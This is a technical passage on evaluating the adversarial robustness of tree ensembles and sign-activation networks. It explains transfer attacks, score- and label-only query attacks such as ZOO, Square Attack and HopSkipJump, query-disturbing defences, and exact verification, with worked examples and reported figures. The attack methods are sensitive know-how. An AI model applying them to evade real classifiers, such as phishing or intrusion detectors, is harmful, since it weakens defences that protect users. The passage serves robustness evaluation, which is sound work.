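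score of class c = Σ e^(−‖x − z‖²) over the z in class c, divided by the same sum over all z

This function has a gradient, and Papernot and colleagues note that examples built on it do fool the original classifier.

They also trained substitutes to imitate each of the five models. Neural substitutes agreed with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 82% to 86% of test images. The decision tree was the hardest model to imitate, with agreement of only 49% to 63%, yet it was also the easiest to fool. Adversarial examples made on a substitute are therefore worth testing on the target even when the two models often disagree.

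*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) examines the trees of a random forest that distinguished 8s from 9s. One node checked whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the result of this test by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. Tree training picks its thresholds from values in the data, so a pixel that is black in nearly all images of one class gets a threshold just above black.

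This explanation also weakens the evidence that the substitute and the tree share weaknesses. If slightly brightening a black pixel is enough to change the tree's prediction, random noise might change it too, and the direction learned from the substitute would matter little. An evaluator should test noise of the same size as a control. The tree is vulnerable either way, but the results show that the substitute helped only if its attack succeeds more often than the noise does.

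The type of budget also matters. Demontis and colleagues found random forests much more robust on Android malware data than on digits. The malware attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 binary features, which leaves most trees unaffected, whereas the L2 attack on digits changes almost every pixel and so affects nearly every path in every tree.

### A random network with sign activations

Xue and Roshan (2018), in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks*, tried a transfer attack on a network with sign activations. Its convolution weights are random, and only its linear classifier is trained. The network applies a sign function to the output of each convolution and averages the results into a long list of features, which the classifier uses to assign the class.

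They asked whether the missing gradient would act as a defence. For this network and three ordinary ones, they trained a small two-layer substitute on the model's answers to STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and used the substitute to build 5,000 adversarial examples.

| Network | Accuracy on transferred examples |
|---|---|
| Random network with sign activations | 51% |
| VGG16 | 58% |
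| ResNet18 | 56% |
| DenseNet40 | 46% |

The sign network's result falls in the middle of those for the differentiable networks, so its flat activations gave it no visible advantage. Xue and Roshan report neither the budget nor how well the substitutes agreed with their targets, so the 51% is a poor measure of the network's robustness. A two-layer substitute is also a crude copy of a convolutional network, and a better substitute might have lowered all four figures.

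### How much depends on the substitute

Many evaluations use a single substitute. For example, *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) attacks a random forest with examples from one convolutional network. Results on tabular data suggest that relying on one substitute is risky. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) attacks random forests and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, both directly, with a genetic search that uses the target's scores, and by transfer from seven neural networks. The table gives accuracy on the class the attacker wants to disguise, such as phishing addresses.

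| Data and target | No attack | Direct search | Transfer, best network | Transfer, worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications, random forest | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% | 55.4% |
| Credit applications, XGBoost | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 58.5% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% | 87.5% |
| Phishing addresses, XGBoost | 97.4% | 16.3% | 46.6% | 77.9% |
| Intensive-care survival, random forest | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% | 47.2% |
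| Intensive-care survival, XGBoost | 80.4% | 35.7% | 56.7% | 73.2% |

On the credit data, an unlucky choice of substitute network would have put the forest's robust accuracy at 55%, when the true figure is at most 6.5%. The direct search also overstated it, by 21 points. On the phishing data, the transfer attack was much weaker than the direct search, so neither attack can replace the other.

The two worst substitutes failed for different reasons. On the credit data, the worst was a network called STG, which kept 52.6% accuracy under attack, so the attack produced few adversarial examples that could transfer. On the phishing data, the worst was TabNet. The attack reduced its accuracy to 9.1%, but most of the changes that fooled it did not fool the trees.

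An adversarial example's success against one kind of target also predicts little about its success against another. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes a test of adversarial digit images, made using one convolutional substitute, on 100 other convolutional networks and 100 random forests. The correlation between how well an example transferred to the networks and to the forests was only 0.24.

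Trying several changes per input makes a transfer attack more likely to succeed. In *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019), which uses loan data, 86.1% of the changes that flipped a neural network's decision also flipped a random forest's. For 95.2% of the applicants, at least one of several changes flipped the forest's decision. Both figures cover only applicants on whom the two models had agreed, so they are transfer rates and do not bound the forest's robust accuracy.

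Simple substitutes are a good place to start. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on strongly regularised models, whose training penalises complexity, transferred better on average than attacks built on complex ones, even with a fifth of the training data. The regularised models' functions are smoother and depend less on which examples happened to be in the training set. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also reports that a substitute's smoothness and its similarity to the target are associated with successful transfer. Copying the target's architecture and training does not necessarily produce the best substitute. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found such copies weaker than substitutes taken from partway through training, and warns that the copies give highly misleading estimates of robustness.

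A conclusion is safer if attacks using different substitutes support it. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) repeats its attack with three substitutes, two of which, logistic regression and XGBoost, gave average success rates of 50.5% and 50.1%.

### Why a failed transfer proves little

If an altered input fools the target, it is an adversarial example however crude the substitute was. But a failed attack may be due entirely to the substitute. Suppose the grey-picture classifier's score is 2 and a substitute has the correct sign for 80 of the 100 weights. If the attacker changes every pixel by ε according to the substitute's signs, 80 changes lower the target's score and 20 raise it, so the score falls by 60ε. The attack then needs a budget of 0.033, instead of 0.02 with every sign correct, and fails at 0.03. Against the same target,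 it needs 0.1 with 60 correct signs and fails at every budget with 50.

Demontis and colleagues showed that, under an L2 budget and with a roughly linear loss, the loss increase from a transfer attack, as a share of the increase from a direct attack, equals the cosine of the angle between the substitute's and target's gradients. When the target's gradient is zero, an evaluator cannot compute this cosine and has to find out indirectly why a transfer attack failed.

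- The substitute may be poor. Besides measuring agreement, the evaluator can train several substitutes on different samples of the data and test whether examples built on one fool the others. If they don't, the examples exploit quirks of a single substitute.
- The boundaries may differ even though the models agree on ordinary inputs. Transfer to networks trained with the 01 loss is poor, for example, which by itself leaves open whether those networks are robust. The check is to repeat the attack with other families of substitute, including a smoothed version of the target if one exists.
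- The budget may be too small for an imperfect direction. The check is to raise it and plot the success rate. In one of the tests by Papernot and colleagues, 22.35% of examples transferred at a budget of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. A steep rise like this suggests that the direction is useful but inexact, and that a better one might succeed within the original budget.
- The attack on the substitute may be weak. Its success rate there should be close to 100%. It should also use the full budget, because an attack that stops as soon as it fools the substitute ends just beyond the substitute's boundary, which may still be on the correct side of the target's.

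*Guessing Smart* (2018) describes a further remedy for the last problem, which is to use the target in the forward pass and the substitute in the backward pass. This is BPDA with a substitute for the whole model. The evaluator checks the target's label after every step and continues until the target misclassifies the input. The same paper warns that direct transfer attacks can fail completely, even after thousands of iterations, if a defender reduces transferability.

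### Modern transfer attacks on stronger defences

In *RobustBlack* (2024, revised February 2026), Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy measured how much a transfer attack can miss by testing recent attacks on ImageNet models from RobustBench with a budget of 4/255. One of the strongest is LGV, which trains a substitute further at a high learning rate and collects many versions of it along the way. LGV succeeded on 87.39% of images against an ordinary network but on 2.17% against one with a defence from 2020.

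That defence is plain adversarial training, which does make a network more robust, but less than these figures suggest. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, ten transfer attacks succeeded on between 1.02% and 2.92% of images, while AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84%. The evaluator can find this gap with AutoAttack because the ResNet50 is differentiable. For a forest or a sign network, which is not, the evaluator might have only the transfer results.

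Running the attacks longer would not have revealed the problem either. When Djilani and colleagues used five times as many iterations, success on the robust network rose by at most about three points. An attack can therefore converge on the substitute and still be far too weak against the target.

These attacks had all used ordinary networks as substitutes. Switching to adversarially trained ones helped more, raising success against robust targets by about six percentage points on average. Against Swin-L, one of the most robust models, the success rate of an attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16%. BASES, which combines many substitutes and adjusts their weights by querying the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. AutoAttack still succeeded about twice as often as BASES, at 25.98%. Against an ordinary target, ordinary substitutes did better by 35 points on average. Djilani and colleagues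 also found that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust substitutes than with those of ordinary ones.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this. It draws substitutes from 68 defended CIFAR-10 models and finds that attacks made on the more robust ones do not transfer better to the other defended models. But all of its substitutes were defended, whereas Djilani and colleagues compared defended substitutes with undefended ones. The results are compatible if a substitute needs the same general kind of training as the target and further robustness adds little.

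Most tree ensembles and binarised networks have had no adversarial training, so an ordinary, strongly regularised substitute is the natural first choice. If the target has had adversarial training, the evaluator should add a substitute with the same kind of training.

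## Attacking with queries alone

A transfer attack may fail only because the substitute model was poor. Query attacks avoid this problem because they run on the target itself. They don't need gradients, whether they use the model's scores or only its label. But many of them estimate the gradient, and where the model's output is flat, that estimate can be zero, just like the true gradient.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

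The most direct estimate changes one feature at a time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, computed

ĝᵢ = ( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here F is a loss computed from the scores, eᵢ is the direction that changes only feature i, and h is a small step, 0.0001 in their experiments. The estimate takes two queries per feature. An input to Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. ZOO therefore updates a random batch of 128 values at a time. On large images, it starts with changes at a much lower resolution and scales them up, and later it samples more often from the regions where the changes have been largest. Chen and colleagues note that in principle the attack works on any classifier that returns scores. But the formula's error shrinks with h² only if F is smooth.

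Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all features at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient of a smoothed function. If u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ is the sampling radius, then

F_σ(x) = average of F(x + σu)

∇F_σ(x) = (1/σ) · average of F(x + σu) · u

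Sarkar and colleagues trained their integer networks with the same formula, applied to weights. It needs no derivative of F because moving x a little has the same effect as moving the whole cloud of samples, and the density of the cloud is smooth. In practice the attacker draws n vectors, uses each in both directions to reduce the noise, and computes

g = (1/2nσ) · Σ ( F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

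PGD then runs as usual, with the sign of g in place of the sign of the gradient.

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) differs mainly in its random vectors, whose entries are all +1 or −1. Uesato and colleagues used it for the re-tests described earlier. They also tried NES and ZOO, and thought the choice among such methods mattered relatively little.

The estimate can be rough, since an L∞ attack uses only the gradient's signs. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) tested FGSM on three ordinary image networks with correct signs for only the 30% of pixels with the largest derivatives, and it still caused a misclassification rate of about 70%. Their attack, SignHunter, searches for the signs directly. It starts from a random pattern of plus and minus changes, flips the whole pattern, then each half, then each quarter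 and so on, and undoes every flip that lowers the loss. With about 2n queries for n features, it does at least as well as FGSM, provided that differences in the loss approximate its derivative well. A flat model doesn't meet that condition, although flipping half the features at once may still change its score.

### Why the step has to be wide

Suppose a tree ensemble gives the true class a score of 0.9 when one feature is below 0.53 and 0.2 when it is above. The input's value for that feature is 0.50. ZOO compares the scores at 0.4999 and 0.5001, finds 0.9 both times and estimates a derivative of zero. More queries with the same step size would give the same estimate.

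The smoothed score does have a slope, because some samples land beyond the threshold. For a jump of size J at distance d, the slope is J · φ(d/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.

| Sampling radius σ | Samples beyond the threshold | Slope of the smoothed score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | none | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.13% | −0.3 |
| 0.03 | 16% | −5.6 |
| 0.3 | 46% | −0.9 |

The slope is steepest when σ equals the distance to the threshold. With a much smaller σ, few samples cross the threshold, while a much larger σ weakens the threshold's effect on the slope and adds the effects of others far beyond the budget. The evaluator can find a workable σ by raising it until a sizable fraction of the paired samples give different scores. Samples may lie outside the budget, because only the final input has to stay within it.

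In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used wide sampling against k-winners-take-all, an activation that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its designers had deliberately made it discontinuous to invalidate the gradient, and had reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 50.0% for an adversarially trained network and 13.1% for an ordinary one, at a budget of 8/255.

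Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss went up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the network's scores along a random direction and saw plateaus separated by jumps, even though the input changed by at most 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient at a point on a plateau doesn't show how the scores change beyond it. For the final attack, they estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the perturbation budget, and took 100 steps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16% on the adversarially trained network and to 0% on the ordinary one, so the activation had made adversarial training less effective.

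The paper's text describes finite differences, but its printed formula averages the gradients at the perturbed points. Averaging gradients can work on k-winners-take-all because its gradients are not zero on the plateaus. In a tree ensemble or a sign network, every gradient would be zero, so anyone copying the method has to average differences between scores instead.

### Random search

Square Attack tries a change to the input and keeps it if the margin falls, without estimating a gradient. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, and the attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero.

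1. Start from an image in which every pixel has already moved by the full budget, up or down.
2. Pick a square at a random place and set each of its colour channels to the original value plus ε or minus ε, at random.
3. Query the model, and keep the new image if its margin is smaller.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each trial can move a whole block of pixels from one end of the budget to the other, so it has a good chance of crossing thresholds that a step of 0.0001 would miss. The square shape suits images because neighbouring pixels tend to act together. For tabular data, where columns have no such neighbours, any random group of features works.

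### Attacks that see only the label

If the model returns only a label, small changes to a correctly classified input usually leave that label unchanged. Decision-based attacks therefore start with an input that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this with a random walk. It starts from a misclassified image, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. In each round, it proposes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original roughly constant, followed by a short step towards the original. If the model still misclassifies the result, the attack moves there. Otherwise, it tries again. It adjusts the lengths of both steps based on how often they succeed. The walk follows the boundary, but most proposals give the attacker little information, and the walk is not guaranteed to converge.

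HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses the labels to estimate a direction.

1. Draw a line from the original to the misclassified input and find the point where the label changes, by repeated halving.
2. Add many small random vectors to this boundary point and query each result.
3. Average the vectors, with a plus sign if the model misclassified the result and a minus sign if it did not. The average points into the region of the wrong class.
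4. Take a step in that direction, shortened if necessary until the model misclassifies the new input.
5. Go back to the first step from there.

MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Sign-OPT* (2019) describes a search over directions instead of images. Let θ be a direction from the original input, and let g(θ) be the distance to the decision boundary in that direction. The smallest g(θ) over all directions is the minimum distortion.

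1. Choose a starting direction that leads to a misclassified input, and find g(θ) by halving.
2. Tilt θ slightly by a random vector u, go the old distance g(θ) along the tilted direction, and query the model once. A wrong label there means that the boundary is now closer.
3. Do this for many vectors u and average them, with a minus sign if the boundary came closer and a plus sign if it did not.
4. Move θ against this average, and measure g(θ) again.

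For each u, the attack checks only whether the distance grew or shrank. This takes one query, whereas measuring the new distance exactly would take a whole search. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab reports that Sign-OPT consistently needed five to ten times fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks, which typically used more than 20,000 per example.

### The grey picture with label-only output

The classifier with 100 grey pixels shows how little information labels can carry. Its score is 2 and its output is +1. Changing one pixel, even all the way to black or white, moves the score by at most 0.5, so the label never flips. Coordinate-wise differences in the label are therefore zero at every step size, and ZOO has no estimated gradient to follow.

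An attacker who first goes to the boundary does much better.

1. Submit random pictures until one gets the wrong class. About 24% do, so this takes around four queries.
2. Search between that picture and the grey one by halving. If the random picture scores −1, the range of scores is 3 wide, and after 15 halvings the attacker is within 3/2¹⁵, or about 0.0001, of a score of zero.
3. From this point, submit 1,000 probes. Each adds 0.01 times a vector u of 100 standard normal numbers.
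4. Multiply each u by the label it produced, +1 or −1, and average the results.

The probes typically move the score by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, a thousand times the leftover from the halving, so each label is in effect the sign of w·u, where w is the vector of weights. The average then has two parts. Along the direction of w, the label always agrees in sign with the component of u, so the average is the mean size of a standard normal number:

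√(2/π) = 0.798

In each of the 99 directions at right angles to w, the label is independent of u, and the average is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1/√1000 = 0.032. Together these noise terms have a length of about √(99/1000) = 0.315. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true weights is therefore about

0.798 / √(0.798² + 0.315²) = 0.93

For the L∞ attack, only the signs matter. Each pixel receives a tenth of the signal, 0.080, against noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. Its sign is wrong only if the noise exceeds 2.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens for about 0.6% of pixels. So the attacker will typically have 99 signs right and one wrong. Changing every pixel of the grey picture by ε against these signs lowers the score by 99ε − ε = 98ε, and the class flips once ε exceeds 2/98 = 0.0204, compared with the true minimum of 0.02. The attack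 takes about 1,020 queries and uses only labels.

At the boundary, one-pixel changes would also work. Brightening a pixel by 0.01 gives the label +1 if its weight is positive and −1 if it is negative, so 100 queries would recover every sign. Coordinate-wise differences failed earlier because the attacker was too far from the boundary. Random probes work better in networks with hidden sign nodes, where changing a single pixel seldom pushes any node across its threshold but changing all pixels together can.

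The attacker can also get informative labels without first moving to the boundary, by adding wide noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each grey pixel makes the score vary by about 2, the size of the margin, and flips 16% of the labels. A thousand such probes give a cosine of about 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.03, almost no labels would flip. In a less regular model, however, wide noise averages over a large region, and the result may be a poor guide to the boundary nearest to the input.

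The more features a model has, the more probes it takes to estimate the direction of its boundary accurately. For n features and N probes at the boundary, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly 2N/(2N + πn). With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and weights of ±1, 1,000 probes give a cosine of 0.41 and the right sign for about 68% of the values. The attack still succeeds with a change of 0.0019 per value, which is about three times the minimum and less than half a brightness step.

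### ZOO, Square Attack and HopSkipJump on tree ensembles

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show what the choice of query attack can do to a verdict. They attacked XGBoost and random forests on four sets of security data: phishing addresses and three collections of network traffic. They summarise each result by a robustness index, the average accuracy over all budgets up to a maximum:

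RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy after an attack with budget ε. A model that keeps 98% accuracy up to a third of the maximum budget, ε_max, and then drops to zero has an index of about 0.33. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), by the same researchers, introduced the index and covered only neural networks. In the study of trees, ε_max is 0.3 standard deviations of each feature.

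| Data | Model | Accuracy without attack | Index under ZOO | Index under HopSkipJump | Index under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 traffic | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 or 0.949 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
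| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

(The paper gives two different values for ZOO on the UNSW-NB15 forest.)

On the phishing data, ZOO barely reduces the accuracy of XGBoost at any budget, so an evaluator who ran only ZOO would call the model almost perfectly robust. But under Square Attack, the index is 0.362. The difference between the two attacks on XGBoost is stable across five random seeds, averaging between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four data sets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

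ZOO did worse than Square Attack despite using more queries. On the phishing data, which has 48 features, it used 980 queries per input at each budget, while Square Attack used 150. Rajhans and Khawarey also varied the share of features that ZOO examined from 12% to 100%, and the number of steps from 20 to 200. Neither change affected the index for XGBoost on the phishing data, but the index for the random forest fell slightly in both tests. They conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to the piecewise-constant surface. That goes a little too far, because they report no test with a wider difference step, and a step long enough to cross thresholds might have recovered part of the signal.

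HopSkipJump needs no scores, yet on XGBoost it did better than ZOO on all four data sets. It did worse than Square Attack on all four, by 0.056 on the NF-ToN-IoT data with 10 features and by 0.456 on the HIKARI-2021 data with 83. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the larger gap to the larger space that the attack has to search with only eight rounds of 20 probes. The shape of the boundary may also contribute. A tree ensemble's boundary consists of flat faces that each depend on a single feature, so short probes around a boundary point give information about only that feature.

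The Square Attack figures are upper bounds from 150 queries on 300 inputs, so the true indices may be lower. They also hold only for an attacker who can change every feature independently. The phishing features take two or three values each, and a shift of 0.3 standard deviations produces values that no real address has. Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that their attacks do not enforce valid inputs. To support a claim about real phishing, the evaluator would have to restrict the search to changes that are possible on a real web page.

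### Query budgets, convergence and restarts

The number of queries an attack needs varies by orders of magnitude with the target and with what the attacker sees.

| Attack and target | What the attacker sees | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack within AutoAttack | All scores | Up to 5,000 |
| NES on Inception-v3, towards a chosen class | All scores | 11,550 (median) |
| The same, with the top score only | Top label and its score | 49,624 (median) |
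| The same, with the label only | Top label | 2.7 million (median) |
| Smoothed gradient on k-winners-take-all | The whole model | About 2 million |

The three rows for Inception-v3 come from Ilyas and colleagues, who used a budget of 0.05 and succeeded on 99.2%, 93.6% and 90% of the images. For the label-only version, they started from an image of the chosen class and applied the same smoothing idea to labels, replacing the missing score with the share of noisy copies that the model still assigned to that class.

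A real attacker may have to pay for each query, but an evaluator who owns the model is limited only by computing time. A low query limit is legitimate if the threat model includes it. Otherwise it just weakens the test. If time is short, a long attack on a few hundred inputs is better than a short attack on thousands, because the short attack overestimates robust accuracy and adding inputs doesn't correct that. With only 100 inputs, though, chance alone can shift a result near 50% by about ten points either way.

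To check whether the query budget was large enough, the evaluator plots the remaining accuracy against the number of queries, with a logarithmic scale for the queries. If the curve is still falling at the right-hand edge, the budget was too small, and the final accuracy only reflects where the attack stopped. For a decision-based attack, which shrinks the distortion gradually, it is better to plot the median distortion. A curve that is flat from the first query is also suspect, because ZOO produces such a curve on XGBoost.

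An attack can also get stuck at a poor solution, where more queries from the same start do not help. Restarting can help, as it did for Square Attack on k-winners-take-all. Tramèr and colleagues measured the effects of settings and restarts separately on an ensemble of differentiable networks that had kept 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size brought accuracy down to 26%, running 250 steps to 10%, and repeating the attack three times to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from misclassified images, then succeeded on the remaining inputs. For decision-based attacks, a restart means a new starting input. On tabular data, good candidates are the training examples nearest to the original that the model puts in another class, and the distance to each is already an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

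Agreement between different kinds of attack is better evidence of robustness than a long run of one attack. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives an example without gradient masking. Its adversarially trained network kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 64.9% under SPSA with a batch of 8,192 and 40 steps. On most images the two attacks reached nearly the same loss, and SPSA rarely did better. PGD cannot be used in this comparison when the model is flat, but the evaluator can compare a random search with a decision-based attack. If one of them breaks many inputs that the other misses, both estimates are probably still some way from the true robust accuracy. Agreement can also mislead. On the binarised networks, an attack with a repaired gradient broke almost every input that Square Attack had missed.

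### When the score is a vote count

Many flat models return only coarse scores. A forest of 100 trees that each cast one vote can only return multiples of 0.01, and a small change to the input will often flip no votes. The wide steps described above help, and so does averaging scores over many samples, which can give values between those multiples. A random search should also accept changes that leave the score the same. If it accepts only strict improvements, it may stay on its first plateau for the rest of the run. Accepting ties lets it move across the plateau, where it can reach inputs with a lower score.

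An evaluator with white-box access can often avoid the problem by reading a finer-grained number from inside the model. In a forest this can be the average of the class proportions stored in the leaves, and in a sign network the weighted sum just before the final sign function. For the grey picture, that sum is the score s(x). Reading it replaces 1,000 probes with 101 queries, one for the picture and one for each pixel, and the step can be as small as ZOO's. Tramèr and colleagues give a similar example in which rounding a network's logits very finely makes every gradient zero, but finite differences still work.

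The same idea works on EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote of three networks with different numerical precision. EMPIR's reported accuracy was 13.5% at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The attack replaced the vote with the average of the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on that average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at the much smaller budget of 0.031. As with any stand-in, an adversarial input counts only if it also fools the real model.

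### Defences that disturb the queries

Some defences target query attacks, much as obfuscated gradients target PGD, by falsifying the model's scores while leaving its labels unchanged. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) analyses one called AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), which divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. With τ = 8, a true margin of 6 appears as 2, and a true margin of 2 appears as 6. An attacker who keeps every change that lowers the visible margin therefore moves away from the boundary.

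Once attackers know this, they can look for a higher visible margin instead. A later version of AAA therefore makes the visible margin rise in some stretches and fall in others. Fu and colleagues overcame much of its effect by alternating between lowering and raising the visible margin, switching direction whenever progress stopped. On ImageNet, the defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

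Their own defence breaks the relation between the true and visible margins into many short pieces, so the attacker cannot tell whether a drop in the visible margin means that the true margin fell or rose. In their experiments it held up better than AAA, including against attacks adapted to it. But the visible margin never differs from the true one by more than τ, so a change that lowers the true margin by more than 2τ must also lower the visible one. Wide steps are therefore still somewhat useful here too.

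None of this alters robust accuracy, because the defence doesn't change the labels. Fu and colleagues say their method neither helps nor hurts against label-only attacks. An evaluator with the model can remove the module and attack the original scores, and one with only query access can switch to HopSkipJump or Sign-OPT.

Defences that add random noise to the input, by contrast, can change the predicted label. The evaluator then has to query each candidate repeatedly and average the results before comparing them. Without this averaging, Square Attack becomes unreliable, as it did on the randomised ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues. Other defences track queries and block users who send many similar inputs. This can protect an online service, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has a copy of the model.

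## Computing the exact answer for tree ensembles and small networks

A query attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, however long it runs. For some models without gradients, the evaluator can compute robust accuracy exactly. A tree ensemble is constant on each of a finite number of boxes, which makes its gradient useless but allows a finite search for the nearest box with a wrong label. The distance from an input to that box is the input's minimum distortion.

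### Three stumps and six boxes

A stump is a decision tree with a single split. Take a classifier that adds up the outputs of three stumps and answers with the sign of the total:

- +1 if x₁ > 0.50, otherwise −1
- +0.6 if x₁ > 0.53, otherwise −0.6
- +0.7 if x₂ > 0.42, otherwise −0.7

The thresholds divide the plane into six boxes. The table gives each box's score and, in brackets, its L∞ distance from the point (0.55, 0.45), which has a score of 2.3.

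| | x₂ ≤ 0.42 | x₂ > 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.50 | −2.3 (0.05) | −0.9 (0.05) |
| 0.50 < x₁ ≤ 0.53 | −0.3 (0.03) | 1.1 (0.02) |
| x₁ > 0.53 | 0.9 (0.03) | 2.3 (0) |

Lowering x₁ alone by 0.03 leaves a score of 1.1, and lowering x₂ alone by 0.03 leaves 0.9. An attacker who tries one feature at a time and watches only the label would therefore find no adversarial example at this budget. Moving to (0.53, 0.42) gives −0.3 and flips the class. The other two boxes with negative scores are 0.05 away, so the minimum L∞ distortion is exactly 0.03.

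An ensemble of thousands of stumps has too many boxes to list, but under an L∞ budget the exact answer can be computed without listing them. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) do this by treating each feature separately. Each stump uses only one feature, and the L∞ norm limits each feature independently, so the attacker's best change to x₁ doesn't depend on x₂. At a budget of 0.03, the two stumps on x₁ can contribute as little as 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the stump on x₂ can contribute −0.7, so the lowest total is −0.3. At 0.029, the threshold on x₂ is out of reach, so the lowest total is 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and the point is certified. For T stumps, the computation is mainly sorting the thresholds and takes time proportional to T log T.

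The shortcut depends on the norm. Under L2, a larger change to one feature leaves less of the budget for the others, so the attacker has to choose how to divide it. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) note in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* that verification is then hard in most cases, even for stumps.

### Why ensembles are harder than single trees

For a single tree of any depth, the evaluator computes the distance to every leaf with a wrong label and takes the smallest. Chen and colleagues showed that one pass through the tree is enough.

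The changes needed to fool different trees in an ensemble can be incompatible. Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees that vote. The input has x₁ = 11, and the attacker may change it by up to 2. The first tree is wrong if x₁ drops to 10, and the second is wrong if x₁ rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, so the majority stays correct. Checking each tree separately would count two lost votes and wrongly suggest that the ensemble is vulnerable.

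Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that such conflicts can make the problem NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They did this by converting 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a tree ensemble. Solving the puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each with three variables. Each clause becomes one tree, which outputs +1 if the clause is satisfied and minus the total number of clauses if it isn't. A single unsatisfied clause makes the sum negative, so finding any input with a positive score solves the puzzle, which is hard even with no limit on the size of the attacker's change.

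Chen and colleagues made the result more precise by turning verification into a problem about graphs.

1. Draw a node for every leaf whose box lies at least partly within the budget.
2. Connect two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap.
3. Look for cliques, groups of nodes that are all connected to each other, with one leaf from every tree.
4. Add up the leaf values in each clique. If any total has the wrong sign, the input is not robust.

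Checking pairs of boxes is enough because each box consists of one interval per feature, and intervals on a line that all overlap in pairs share a common point. In the stump example at a budget of 0.03, the leaf for x₁ ≤ 0.50 is out of reach. The remaining five leaves form four cliques, with totals of 2.3, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.3.

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the exact search takes a time of order

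min { n^K , (2Kn)^d }

Many trees are therefore manageable if there are few features. With 100 trees of eight leaves and two features, the first expression is 8¹⁰⁰, but the second is 1,600², or about 2.6 million. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, neither expression is useful in practice, and the evaluator has to hope the actual model is easier than the worst case.

### Handing the problem to a solver

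Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose software can solve such programs exactly. For the stumps, let p₁ be 1 if the altered input has x₁ ≤ 0.50 and 0 otherwise, and define p₂ and p₃ in the same way for x₁ ≤ 0.53 and x₂ ≤ 0.42. Flipping a stump lowers the score by twice its size, so the program is to minimise the distortion b subject to

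p₁ ≤ p₂

2.3 − 2p₁ − 1.2p₂ − 1.4p₃ ≤ 0

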